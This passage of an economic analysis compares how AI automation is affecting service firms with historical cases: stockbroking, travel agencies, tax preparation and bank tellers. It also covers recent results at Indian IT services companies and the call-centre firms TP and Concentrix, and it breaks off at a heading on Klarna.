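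Evidence from AI trials suggests that mismatches are real, but that firms can often benefit from AI despite them. PSG's recruiters took longer to make offers when an AI had done the interviews, yet more applicants started work and stayed. Customer service agents with an AI assistant worked faster while doing much the same job as before. In the model's terms, a mismatch there cost less than the AI saved, so partial automation was worthwhile. A law firm or an audit office may have more to redesign, but AT&T's sixty years are a poor guide to how long that would take.

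AT&T could also automate slowly because a rival with better switches still needed a telephone network. AT&T refused to connect many independent companies to its network and bought others. A new law or accounting firm faces no such barrier. It can plan its drafting, checking and pricing around AI from the start, while an established firm has to change the way it already does them. Links between tasks may therefore delay established firms without delaying automation across the industry.

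## What happened to other service firms that met a cheaper rival?

Stockbrokers, travel agents, tax preparers and banks had less protection from competition than AT&T when cheaper ways of serving their customers appeared. The brokerage Charles Schwab cut its own prices and grew, while nearly a third of American travel agencies disappeared in eight years. The tax preparer H&R Block is still growing, and banks kept their tellers for decades before teller numbers fell sharply.

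### Stockbroking

In the 1990s, brokers at full-service stockbroking firms advised customers and earned a commission on each trade. Customers of Merrill Lynch, the largest such firm, often paid $300 a trade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch Will Offer Online Discount Trading* (1999). Online brokers usually charged between $8 and $30.

Schwab had been a discount broker since 1974. In 1998 it merged its online and traditional services and cut the price of online trades for most customers, and by 1999 it charged $29.95 a trade. Charles Schwab's *Form 10-K* (1999) shows that its average commission per trade fell, but customers traded so much more that its total commissions rose.

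| Schwab's revenue, $m | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions | 1,174 | 1,309 | +12% |
| Mutual fund service fees | 428 | 559 | +31% |
| Interest, after interest paid | 354 | 476 | +35% |
| All revenue, including other sources | 2,299 | 2,736 | +19% |

The price cut put only about half of Schwab's revenue at risk, because the rest didn't come from commissions. A customer who came for a cheap trade might also leave cash with Schwab or buy a mutual fund, and Schwab earned money on both. Cannibalisation therefore cost Schwab less than it would have cost a firm that earned only commissions.

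Schwab also cut its price in 1998, when share prices were rising quickly, and some of the extra trading would have happened at the old price. Its commissions on Nasdaq shares, which included many technology companies, rose 30%, while those on exchange-listed shares fell 8%. After the market fell in 2000, Schwab cut almost a quarter of its staff, according to the American National Business Hall of Fame's *Charles Schwab*. The 1998 results probably overstate how much extra business a price cut would bring in an ordinary year.

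Merrill Lynch had about 15,000 brokers who stood to lose income from cheap trades. In March 1999 it offered online trading to just 55,000 customers, about 1% of its accounts. These customers' accounts had no charge per trade, so the brokers lost no commissions (the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch Tiptoes Into Online Trading*).

Less than three months later, Merrill announced that from December all its customers could trade online for $29.95, exactly Schwab's price. A customer who had been paying $300 a trade would have to trade ten times as often for Merrill to earn the same commission. Merrill's shares fell 10% that day. According to the Deseret News, Merrill had debated the move for months and finally made it because it was losing business to online brokers so quickly.

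Merrill was delayed partly because it had to win over its brokers. It promised to make up the lost income of those hit hardest for up to two years, but experts still expected rivals to try to hire unhappy brokers away. Schwab, by contrast, told investors that it generally didn't lose customers when a representative left. Its representatives worked in teams, and any team could look up a customer's account.

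Merrill planned to replace commissions with fees for advice and for managing customers' money. It expected to need more brokers for this, and aimed to have 20,000 by 2005. It would also give customers with at least $100,000 a new option of unlimited trading for a minimum of $1,500 a year, which would provide Merrill with a steady income however often they traded.

Commissions kept falling, and in 2019 Schwab stopped charging them on online share trades. Commissions had made up 48% of its revenue in 1998, but Refinitiv (2019) estimated that the 2019 change cost it only about 7% of revenue, compared with 11% at its rival E*Trade and a quarter or more at TD Ameritrade. Schwab had gradually come to earn its income mainly from the money customers kept with it rather than from their trades. Most law firms and call centres have no comparable second source of income, so they would find it much harder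 to offer their main service for free.

### Travel agencies

Travel agents used to book flights at no visible charge to the traveller. The airline paid the agent 10% of the fare, and air tickets made up about 60% of agents' business, according to Travel Weekly's *Hard to love*. Airlines paid this commission because they depended on agents, who issued tickets for roughly eight in ten passengers at most big airlines (the Los Angeles Times' *Delta Caps Travel Agent Commissions* (1995)).

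In February 1995 Delta Air Lines capped travel agents' commission on a domestic round trip at $50. American and Northwest followed the next day, and three more airlines did so within a week, according to Business Travel News. *The Travel Agency System Today* (2002), by a national commission that studied the industry for Congress, lists the later cuts. The last column shows how they affected an agent selling a $600 domestic round trip.

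| From | Standard domestic commission | On a $600 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $60 |
| February 1995 | 10%, up to $50 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, up to $50 | $48 |
| October 1999 | 5%, up to $50 | $30 |
| August 2001 | 5%, up to $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 |

Travel agents could have fought the commission cuts by steering travellers to TWA, an airline that restored its old commission after settling an antitrust case. But TWA's sales didn't increase, and several months later it brought the cap back. Delta, which had started the cuts, lost no agency business.

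The damage was hard to see at first. Analysts had predicted that the caps would close 5,000 agency offices, but at the end of 1996 there were 47,286, about 1% more than a year earlier (FlightGlobal, 1997). Independent agencies were closing while offices serving business travellers multiplied in the economic boom. Travel agencies' total workforce also grew, from 159,000 in 1994 to 173,000 in 1998 (Sutch, *Employees of transportation service firms*).

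Travel agents lost income well before they lost sales. Their commissions peaked at $6.64bn in 1997 and fell to $4.8bn in 2000, while their ticket sales were still growing. Airlines began taking bookings online only in 1996, and in 2002 the internet still accounted for just 15% or so of tickets.

The airlines then used their websites to take the sales too, offering fares that were sometimes hundreds of dollars below anything an agent could find. *The Travel Agency System Today* concludes that savings on booking fees, which averaged almost $11 a ticket, couldn't justify such a gap, and that the airlines were using the cheap fares to bypass agents.

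Most agencies began charging travellers directly. Fewer than 3% did so before 1995, but 95% were expected to by 2002. A consultant found that customers accepted fees of up to $25 but would probably resist $40. A $25 fee is less than half the commission an agent once earned on the $600 ticket, and it made booking through the agent more expensive than booking with the airline. Some agents moved into cruises, tours and other products, which took longer to build up.

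By mid-2002 the number of travel agencies had fallen 31%, from a peak of 23,937 in 1994 to 16,470. The recession and the September 2001 attacks account for some of the later closures. In 2001, ticket sales through agents fell 16% and agents' commissions fell 25%. Large agencies did better because airlines kept paying them bonuses for meeting sales targets.

The trade has since settled at a much smaller size. The United States had 61,500 travel agents in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* projects almost no change by 2035. The 2025 figure counts only travel agents, whereas the 1998 figure of 173,000 included everyone an agency employed, so comparing them overstates the fall in jobs.

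### Tax preparation

Tax software has been on sale in the United States since the 1980s. A program such as TurboTax asks the customer questions, does the arithmetic and fills in the forms, for much less than most people would pay a preparer. Such software looks like a serious threat to H&R Block, which has traditionally prepared returns in its offices.

Yet H&R Block's labour model has survived some forty years of cheaper competition. Its revenue grew 4.9% to $3.95bn in the year to June 2026. H&R Block (2026) attributes the growth mainly to higher average charges and more returns prepared with a person's help at its own offices, along with growth abroad and in its small-business software. Its wage bill also rose, because preparing more returns still takes more staff time.

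H&R Block also sells its own do-it-yourself tax software. In the year to June 2025, revenue from the software grew 9.7%, compared with 6.1% for assisted preparation, according to MarketBeat (2025). When an office customer switches to the software, H&R Block earns less from them but keeps some revenue that it would lose if they switched to TurboTax.

The most likely reason people still pay for help is reassurance. Most taxpayers can't tell whether their return is right, and a mistake may lead to a penalty years later. A paid preparer has to sign the return, but the taxpayer remains responsible for it, so customers are paying more for confidence than to shift the blame. H&R Block's accounts can't prove this because they don't show why customers paid.

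They also don't show how other tax preparers have fared. Small preparers may have closed and their clients moved to H&R Block. Higher average charges could mean that customers with simple returns have switched to software, leaving those with complicated ones. That would resemble the retreat to more demanding customers that Christensen described, which can be profitable for a long time. The reported growth covers company-owned offices, so some of it could come from buying offices from franchisees.

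### Bank tellers

Bank tellers differ from the other three groups because customers never paid directly for tellers' time. A bank earns most of its money from loans and deposits, and tellers are one of the costs of attracting them. When American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, they automated their own work and kept the savings.

Banks spent part of the savings from cash machines on more branches. Bessen (2015) reports in *Tellers, toil and technology* that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew 43%. Tellers also spent more time getting to know customers and selling them financial products, which cash machines couldn't do.

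Growth in branches didn't quite offset the smaller staffs. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. The number of urban branches rose by 43%, which implies about 7% fewer tellers in them. The national total still rose slightly, from 500,000 tellers in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000 (Econlife, 2015). The two sets of figures cover different years and places, but in both, job losses were far smaller than people expected.

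Banks would have opened some of the new branches even without cash machines, because states, and later Congress, were removing old limits on where banks could operate.

Then customers stopped needing the branch because they could pay bills online and deposit a cheque by photographing it, and banks began closing branches. There were about 600,000 tellers in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, and 339,200 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects another 13% fall by 2035. The Bureau expects online banking to reduce visits and newer machines to take over more of the remaining work, such as issuing debit cards.

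Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, but mobile phones later made branches less necessary. The essayist David Oks, quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" displaces workers. His claim fits tellers well, but it fits AT&T's operators less well, because a machine took over their main task and many lost their jobs while customers kept making telephone calls.

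### Why the outcomes differed

Schwab and the travel agents fared differently largely because Schwab controlled how it was paid. It decided when to cut its price and what else to sell to the customers it attracted. Airlines set the travel agents' pay and were also building a way to do without them. Many travellers liked their agents but had never paid for the service, and they wouldn't pay much when asked.

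Call centres are in a similar position. A company hires a call centre to deal with its customers, much as airlines relied on agents to sell tickets, and the company can automate the queries itself. Callers who would rather speak to a person can't keep the call centre in business, because they don't pay for it. Law firms and consultancies mostly deal directly with whoever pays them, so a client's trust is worth more to them. An exception is a lawyer paid by an insurer, which may care more about the cost than the person being defended does.

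Outcomes also depended on whether customers bought more when prices fell. People trade shares more often when trading is cheap, but they file one tax return a year whatever it costs. Companies likewise won't buy many more audits if audits get cheaper. Routine legal advice may be more like share trading. A company that signs small contracts without reading them closely might have a lawyer check them all if the price fell far enough.

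More demand doesn't necessarily mean more work for people. Every new bank branch needed tellers, but Schwab's customers placed 54% of their trades online in 1998, and those trades didn't need a broker. If AI handles the additional contracts, the law firm's revenue could grow without more lawyers.

Reassurance protected H&R Block but only partly protected Merrill. A Merrill broker in New Jersey said that many wealthy customers had kept their accounts with the firm but moved some of their money to cheaper online brokers. They still wanted advice but didn't want to pay $300 a trade. Similarly, a law firm's clients could have AI draft a contract and pay a lawyer only to review it. Auditors have stronger protection because the law requires many companies to have an outside auditor sign their accounts, but this requirement doesn't protect the hours of work that junior staff do before the auditor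 signs.

Finally, staff could delay the change only if customers would follow them. Merrill had to compensate its brokers because they could take clients to a competitor, but the brokers only postponed the change because customers could open an account elsewhere. Travel agents were spread across more than 20,000 businesses and couldn't punish Delta or reward TWA. Law-firm partners have at least as much power as Merrill's brokers, since they often have close ties to clients and also own the firm. A law firm might have to guarantee some partners' income while it changes its prices, as Merrill did.

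### The limits of these comparisons

It is easy to choose a historical example for the way it ended, and the lesson drawn from bank tellers depends on the year in which the account stops. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI as still in an "ATM phase" and uses tellers to question the fear that jobs are about to disappear for good. Oks uses the same example as a warning. The number of tellers roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010, but most of that gain was gone by 2025.

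Early results were also misleading for travel agencies. Someone writing at the end of 1996 could have cited the growing number of offices and record commissions as evidence that travel agents had adapted. Company results from the first two or three years of AI agents could mislead in the same way, particularly if a strong economy is bringing in extra work.

These four trades are useful partly because they ended differently, but for the same reason we can't use them to judge whether a typical service firm is more likely to end up like Schwab or like a travel agency. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of payment, demand, reassurance and staff resistance, especially when a stock-market boom or a recession affected the outcome. It is safer to ask how a particular firm gets paid and what its clients value before looking for a precedent, and to use different precedents for different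 parts of its work.

AI also differs from all four cheaper methods, each of which did a narrow job and left people other work to move to. Tellers took up selling, brokers concentrated on advice and travel agents turned to tours. A firm can use one AI model to draft contracts, review them, explain them to the client and negotiate changes. The model may do some of these tasks badly today, but a better one could improve all of them at once. A service firm that moves its staff to harder work may therefore have to move them again much sooner than banks did.

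AI's mistakes can be hard for customers to spot, which could slow the shift to AI services. A customer can count the notes from a cash machine and see the price of an online trade. Tax software follows written rules, so its maker can test it against known answers. But a contract drafted by AI may contain an error that only a lawyer would notice, which gives clients a reason to keep paying for a person's judgment.

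AI is also easier to get than the technology in these earlier cases. Merrill needed months to test its trading system, and analysts doubted that a full-service firm could handle so many online customers. Airlines had to build websites before they could bypass travel agents. A company that wants to do without its call centre can start by subscribing to an AI service.

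## What is AI doing to India's IT services companies?

India is the largest current test of how AI affects firms that sell people's time. The country's five biggest IT services companies, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, employ well over a million people, who write, test and maintain software and run computer systems, mostly for American and European clients. All five are still growing, most of them slowly, and four are hiring. But at the three largest, work they label as AI accounts for nearly all recent growth, and the rest of the business is flat or shrinking.

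### Results up to September 2026

The table gives results for the quarter that ended in September 2026. Growth is in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates.

| | Revenue growth on a year earlier | Operating margin | Change in staff during the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24.0% | +4,258 |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21.0% | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% | +6,450 |
| Wipro | 0.6% | 16.5% | −6,716 |
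| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% | +1,928 |

The growth rates and margins come from Dhruvaraj's *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026). The staff figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) and, for Tech Mahindra, Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). HCLTech grew 2.3% from the previous quarter, Infosys 1.2% and TCS 0.5%, while Wipro's IT revenue was flat.

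TCS's yearly growth looks better than it is because it is measured against a weak quarter. Revenue in the September 2025 quarter was 3.3% lower than a year earlier, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*, so even after the recent growth, revenue is slightly lower than it was two years ago.

Infosys' year-on-year revenue growth fell from 4.1% in the March quarter (Infosys' *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%*, 2026) to 2.4% in the June quarter and 1.5% in the September quarter. In April it forecast growth of 1.5–3.5% for the year to March 2027, and in October it cut the forecast to 1–2%. Its finance chief blamed soft volumes, strong competition and clients' demands for higher productivity (Dhruvaraj's *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*).

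Acquisitions make some of the forecasts look healthier. BNP Paribas reviewed 15 Indian IT companies and found that their forecast cuts were larger when it excluded revenue from acquired firms (IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026)). HCLTech's April forecast of 1% to 4% growth excluded two acquisitions that hadn't yet closed. By October, the company was forecasting 2.5% to 4%. If the new range includes those acquisitions, the increase is weak evidence of stronger demand.

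New contract signings have been mixed. TCS signed $9.6bn in the September quarter, down from just over $10bn a year earlier (The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025)). HCLTech's new deals rose from $2.6bn to $3.3bn over the same period. Infosys signed $5.2bn of large deals, up from $3.6bn in the June quarter, but one of them was worth more than $2bn. Wipro's bookings came to $2.6bn. The companies count different kinds of contract and will earn the money over several years, so these totals are a poor guide to which company is doing best.

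### How AI deflation works

AI deflation, the shrinking of revenue from existing services, mostly happens when contracts come up for renewal. The Indian brokerage Kotak, quoted in The Tribune's *IT services growth to stay range-bound at 3 per cent*, says this deflation first appeared in renewals of large multi-year contracts rather than in early trials of generative AI. Clients can only judge how much effort the work now takes once they use AI in their daily operations.

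Because few contracts renew in any one year, a small annual fall in average prices can mean large cuts on the contracts that do renew. Kotak's base case is that AI lowers prices by 3.5%. If that is a yearly rate, and a fifth of a company's revenue comes up for renewal each year, renewed contracts would need an average discount of 17.5%.

The published estimates look similar but cover different things.

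| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | 3–5% a year | The 40% of the industry most exposed to AI |
| HCLTech | 2–3% a year | HCLTech's own mix of services |
| Kotak | 3.5% | Prices across the industry |
| ICICI Direct, a brokerage | 2–3% a year | Traditional IT services |

In the *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Vijayakumar applied the 3–5% fall only to exposed services such as application support, infrastructure operations and customer support, but Kotak applies it to the whole industry. If exposed services make up 40% of the industry's revenue, a 3–5% fall in them would reduce total revenue by 1.2–2%. For HCLTech to lose 2–3% of its total revenue, at least 60% of its business would have to be in exposed services.

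Vijayakumar expects the rest of the market to make up for the loss. By his estimate, 55% of the market is services that AI can help, such as data and cybersecurity, and these are growing at 10% or more a year. The last 5%, which includes building AI data centres and designing chips, is growing at 30%. At those rates, the whole market would be growing by at least 5% a year. But according to Gartner figures in The Tribune, IT services grew 3.1% in 2025 and will grow 4.2% in 2026. Either the exposed services are shrinking faster than Vijayakumar thinks or the others are growing more slowly. He also said the newest services could exceed 20% of the market in five years, but at his growth rates they would reach only about 13%.

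All three sources expect deflation to last only a few years. Kotak expects two or three years of it, followed by new work such as preparing clients' data and supervising their AI agents. That seems optimistic. With five-year contracts, a single round of renewals takes five years, and clients can ask for another discount in the next round if AI has improved.

### When deflation hurts margins

Kotak describes three ways a contract renewal can go. Suppose a client pays an IT company $100m a year for work that costs the company $80m, all of it for staff, and AI then cuts the effort needed by 15%.

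| $m a year | Price | Cost | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Price and staff both cut by 15% | 85 | 68 | 17 | 20% |
| Price cut by 15%, staff kept | 85 | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| Price held, client gets 25% more work | 100 | 85 | 15 | 15% |

If the company cuts its staff in line with the price, its margin doesn't change, though it earns $3m less. If it cuts the price and keeps the staff, most of the profit disappears. In the third case, it does more work for the same revenue. Kotak expects this to lower margins too, but the effect depends on how much extra work the client gets. In this example, the margin would rise if the client got less than about 18% more work.

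Kotak doesn't know how common each kind of renewal is. In the September quarter, all five companies roughly matched or improved on their June-quarter margins. HCLTech's rose 1.3 percentage points, which the company partly credited to its own use of AI. But restructuring costs had lowered its June margin, which would otherwise have been 17.5% (HCLTech), so a fall in those costs may account for up to half of the improvement. TCS's margin was 1.2 points lower than a year earlier.

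### The weaker rupee

The fall in the rupee also helped margins. Infosys's revenue grew 10.7% year on year in rupees but only 1.3% in dollars (EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026)), which means a dollar bought about 9% more rupees than a year before. Indian IT companies earn mostly foreign currency and pay many of their staff in rupees, so their costs fall relative to their revenue when the rupee weakens.

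If nothing else changed, a currency movement of that size would raise a 21% margin by about three points at a company with half its costs in rupees. TCS's margin fell anyway. Pay rises and new investment could explain this just as well as price cuts, and HCLTech had said in April that it would spend its currency gain on sales and AI. But a steady margin in a year when the rupee fell so much is weak evidence that AI deflation is harmless.

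Exchange rates distort the headline revenue figures even more. TCS reported revenue growth of 11.2% in rupees, four times its growth in constant currency.

### What counts as AI revenue

Three of the five companies publish a figure for AI revenue. "Annualised" here means the latest quarter multiplied by four.

| | Annualised AI revenue | Share of all revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
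| TCS | $3.1bn | Just over 10% | 19% |
| Infosys | About $2.2bn | 10.5% | 29% |
| HCLTech | $0.9bn | About 6% | 28% |

Each company decides what to count as AI work. HCLTech (2025) counts what it calls Advanced AI, which includes AI agents, AI engineering and "physical AI" (AI in machines and equipment). Its AI deals also include data centre work, which doesn't replace any of its older services. HCLTech says nearly all its deals now have some AI component, so a company with a loose definition could count most of its new work as AI.

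Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how the companies' non-AI revenue is changing. Based on the 8.2% AI share of revenue reported in Infosys' *AI Revenues at 8.2% in Q1; Resilient Operating Margin of 21.1%* (2026), Infosys's AI revenue rose by about $120m between the June and September quarters. Its total revenue rose by about $60m, so its other revenue fell by about 1.3%. According to Dhruvaraj's *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion*, TCS's annualised AI revenue rose from $2.6bn to $3.1bn in the same quarter, which implies that its other revenue fell by about 1%. At HCLTech, AI accounts for almost all the growth of the past year.

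At that rate, Infosys's other revenue would fall about 5% a year, more than Kotak or ICICI Direct expects from AI deflation. But some of the fall may be relabelling. When a client adds an AI agent to an old support contract, Infosys may start counting the contract as AI revenue even if the client pays the same. Clients may also have cut spending for reasons unrelated to AI.

TCS says its AI work earns a higher margin than the company average and that its overall prices are broadly stable. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, says AI brings growth but also pushes prices down.

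### Weak demand and clients' own offices

The slowdown began before AI could have caused much of it. The companies had already faced weak demand for several quarters when AI emerged as a new threat, according to the rating agency ICRA's *Navigating a low growth cycle amid GenAI driven uncertainties* (2026). Global spending on IT services grew by an average of 5% a year over the past decade but only 3% in 2025, according to Kotak. Parekh also blames wars, interest rates and tariffs for clients' caution.

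Differences between sectors also point to causes other than AI. Infosys's revenue from high-tech clients fell 17.3% year on year, while TCS's revenue from technology and services clients grew 4.8%. In life sciences, Infosys's revenue grew 32.5%, while TCS's life sciences and healthcare revenue grew 0.5%. The two companies define these sectors differently, but a general fall in the price of IT work wouldn't produce such opposite results. Gaining or losing a few large clients could produce them. HCLTech, for example, expected two American clients to take about half a percentage point off its growth this year, for reasons specific to those clients.

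AI can also reduce the companies' revenue by diverting clients' spending, even where it saves no labour. Total technology spending grew 10.9% in 2025, more than three times as fast as spending on IT services, and Kotak says the extra money is going to chips, AI models and software. A client that has spent its budget on these may postpone a project it would have outsourced. Cheaper delivery won't bring that project back, although the client may later need help connecting the new AI to its old systems.

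Clients' own offices in India are another possible cause. A company that directly hires engineers in Bengaluru gets the lower wages without paying an outsourcer's margin, and the outsourcer loses revenue whether or not anyone uses AI. Work can also move from these offices to outsourcers. In October 2026, TCS announced it would take over the Indian centre of the American retailer Best Buy. That deal adds revenue at TCS but doesn't mean companies in general are buying more IT services.

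### Why are the companies hiring?

The five companies added 16,055 people in the six months to September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure was low mainly because TCS had cut nearly 20,000 jobs. TCS has since added staff for three quarters in a row and employed 598,056 people at the end of September (Prokerala's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026)).

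Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, says headcount at India's IT services companies is still growing largely in line with revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is quickly replacing their staff, and it suggests their labour model has changed less than their announcements about AI imply.

The hiring isn't a sign of strong demand either. The increase is little more than 1% of the workforce, and most of it is new graduates. TCS says it deliberately built a larger "bench" of paid staff waiting for client work, so some of its new employees aren't yet earning revenue. It has also hired more subcontractors, who aren't included in the headcount.

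The kinds of jobs the companies are cutting are the strongest sign of AI's effect. Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that the companies are not replacing all the staff they lay off, particularly those with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Vijayakumar's list of services exposed to AI includes much of this work.

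### Are they cutting their own revenue first?

Infosys's management acknowledges that AI is beginning to cannibalise its traditional services, though it says new AI work makes up the difference (The Week's *Indian IT faces AI reset*). HCLTech goes further and makes changing its own services the first priority of its AI strategy. Its focus on AI has won deals "sometimes at the expense of core services", according to Business Standard's *Strong Q2 performance, services guidance upgrade positive for HCLTech*.

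So these incumbents do give up existing revenue, but it is less clear that they do so before they have to. At a renewal, the client can ask for other bids, and Kotak says the companies now compete for the same deals "at the same productivity benchmarks". A company that refuses to cut its price may lose the whole contract. The replacement effect is weak here because the company will lose the old profit whether or not it cuts its price.

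It is much stronger in the middle of a contract, when the company has an agreed price and rivals can't easily bid. A company that cut its price then would clearly be acting first. Vijayakumar's offer to show clients what AI could save them comes closest. HCLTech has installed AI Force, its software for automating IT work, for 75 clients, but it could use the software to lower its own costs without lowering their bills.

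The evidence that companies benefit from moving early is also mixed. In the year to March 2026, HCLTech's revenue grew 3.9% in constant currency, compared with 3.1% at Infosys, and its new bookings held steady at $9.3bn despite AI deflation. In the September quarter, however, TCS grew slightly faster year on year than HCLTech, and Tech Mahindra grew almost three times as fast as HCLTech. In April, Tech Mahindra's managers had dismissed concerns about AI deflation. Kotak credits the company with a successful turnaround and large telecom contracts. A company that wins work from its rivals can grow quickly even while prices fall.

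HCLTech's total also includes a software business whose revenue shrank 4.1% in the year to March. The company's services revenue grew 4.8%, which makes its choice look better. But HCLTech might have won the same contracts by cutting prices only when clients asked.

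## What happened when companies automated customer service?

The two largest call-centre companies have lost little revenue so far, even though call centres look easier to automate than most IT work because many customer queries are short and similar. At Teleperformance, now called TP, ordinary customer service is still growing slightly, and the losses come mainly from content moderation. Companies that automated their own customer service have replaced a lot of human work, but the payments firm Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia both had to reverse part of what they did.

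### Results at TP and Concentrix

The French company TP and its American rival Concentrix answer calls and messages for other businesses. Each employs several hundred thousand people. The table shows their year-on-year revenue growth, excluding the effect of exchange rates.

| 2026 | TP | Concentrix |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −2.2% | About +2% |
| Second quarter | −1.2% | +0.6% |
| Third quarter | −1.2% | About −0.5% |

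TP's figures, which also leave out acquisitions, come from TP (2026), TP's *2026 first half results* (2026) and ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d'affaires 2026* (2026). Concentrix's quarters end a month earlier than TP's, and its first- and third-quarter figures are estimates. Concentrix (2026) reports growth of 0.6% for the second quarter and 1.3% for the half-year, which implies about 2% for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue fell 1.2% before adjusting for exchange rates, according to StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026), and Concentrix had expected exchange rates to account for about 0.75 points of any change.

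TP's weak spot is Trust & Safety, whose staff check posts, images and videos for online platforms. TP blames the unit's sharp decline on stronger competition and on automation, which has reduced the volume of work. Excluding Trust & Safety, the group grew 1.7% in the first half of the year and 2.0% in the third quarter. If Trust & Safety made up a tenth of TP's revenue a year ago, it must have shrunk by about a third to reduce the group's growth as much as it did.

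Moderation suits automation better than customer service does. A few platforms send huge numbers of similar items, so the fixed cost per item is tiny, and nobody is waiting on the line to speak to a person. The platforms also employ their own AI engineers and can do the work without TP. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on what users can post, which leaves less to remove and may explain some of the fall.

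Customer service, TP's largest source of revenue in both its main regions, grew by a few per cent at most in the first half and slightly faster in the third quarter. TP's telephone interpreters also billed more minutes, even though AI translates well. So the results of TP, the largest outsourcer, don't yet show AI shrinking the market for human customer service.

Both companies also blame offshoring, which lowers revenue without any automation. If a client pays $30 an hour for agents in the United States and $12 for agents in India, moving the work to India cuts the outsourcer's revenue from it by 60%, even though people still answer every call. TP's customer service revenue grew while clients were moving work to cheaper countries, so the hours its agents worked probably grew faster than the revenue.

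### Forecasts and margins

In July, TP expected its revenue to grow by up to 2% in 2026. In November it forecast a fall of 1.5% to 2.5%, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026). TP attributed the change to a faster-than-expected decline in moderation and worse conditions in the industry. Revenue had fallen 1.5% over the first nine months, so the new forecast implies a fall of between 1.5% and about 5.5% in the last quarter. TP doesn't expect an early recovery.

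TP kept its profit target, a margin of about 14.6% before one-off costs. In the first half, that margin was 13.6%, the same as a year earlier. But this excludes €109m of restructuring costs, mostly from a programme to cut overheads and use AI internally. Operating profit after these and other costs fell 19%, from €530m to €430m. TP expects the programme to cost €120m to €140m this year and eventually to save €150m to €170m a year. If it saves that much, it will pay for itself within about a year.

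TP's margin in the Americas fell from 11.5% to 9.4%. The company attributes this mostly to rising wages in Latin America and to exchange rates, so AI isn't the main reason.

Concentrix's operating margin before one-off costs fell from 13.6% to 11.8% in the first quarter and from 12.6% to 11.9% in the second. In the third, a slightly different measure of margin rose by 0.3 points, which management credited to automation and tighter spending. The company forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $2.44bn, around 4% to 5% less than a year earlier. It cites offshoring and cuts to customer support by some very large technology clients, and expects these effects to fade by the second half of next year.

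Concentrix also says that more than half its revenue now comes from services it launched in the past three years, many of them using AI, and that revenue from these services is growing 30% a year. Its total revenue is slightly down, so revenue from its older services must have fallen by about 20% in a year, a large drop that the total doesn't show. Some of that drop is probably clients moving from an old service to a new one, as with the AI revenue that Indian IT companies report.

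TP's accounts show less benefit from AI. It had about 1,400 AI projects at the end of September, more than twice as many as a year before, and over 35% of its clients used at least one of its AI products. ABC Bourse notes that TP has not yet said how much these contribute financially. TP's other growing businesses include preparing data for companies that train AI models, work that still needs people.

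### Why a falling share price isn't lost business

Investors have been far more pessimistic than the revenue figures would suggest. Concentrix shares fell 17.5% on the morning of 30 June because the company lowered its forecast for the year, even though the quarter's revenue and adjusted profit had matched expectations (StockStory's *Why Concentrix (CNXC) Stock Is Nosediving* (2026)). On 30 September, TP's shares dropped about 6% after Concentrix cut its outlook again, as ABC Bourse's *TP est plombé par l'abaissement de perspectives de son concurrent Concentrix* (2026) reports. TP had announced nothing that day. Its shares lost another 15% after it cut its own forecast in November, according to BFM Bourse's *Victime expiatoire de l'IA, l'ex-Teleperformance TP livre une croissance décevante*.

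A share price is an estimate of all the profit a company will earn for its owners in future. It can halve before a single client leaves, if enough investors come to expect that clients will. At the end of September a Concentrix share cost $22.35, and the company expected adjusted earnings of about $11 a share this year. At that price, two years of such earnings would repay the investment, so investors clearly don't expect them to last. (The adjusted figure also flatters the company, because it leaves out restructuring and several other costs.)

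Debt magnifies the movements in Concentrix's share price. The company owed about $4.1bn more than it held in cash, while its shares were worth $1.5bn in total. When the share price fell from $25.47 to $22.35 after the September results, shareholders lost 12%, but the value of the whole business, including its debt, fell by less than 4%.

Accounting losses can mislead in the same way. Concentrix wrote off $1.5bn of goodwill in its 2025 financial year, when its revenue was $9.8bn. Goodwill is what a company paid for its acquisitions beyond the value of their separate assets. Writing it off means the company now expects less profit from them, so the loss again reflects a forecast. The operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, 37% of revenue, very likely also came from a goodwill write-off, since the adjusted margin rose.

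Investors can also correctly predict that a company's revenue will fall but be wrong about why. TP's shares fell sharply in February 2024, when Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents. In the first half of 2025, TP's revenue was still 1.5% higher than a year earlier. It is falling now, but mostly because of content moderation, which was unrelated to Klarna's announcement.

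### Klarna

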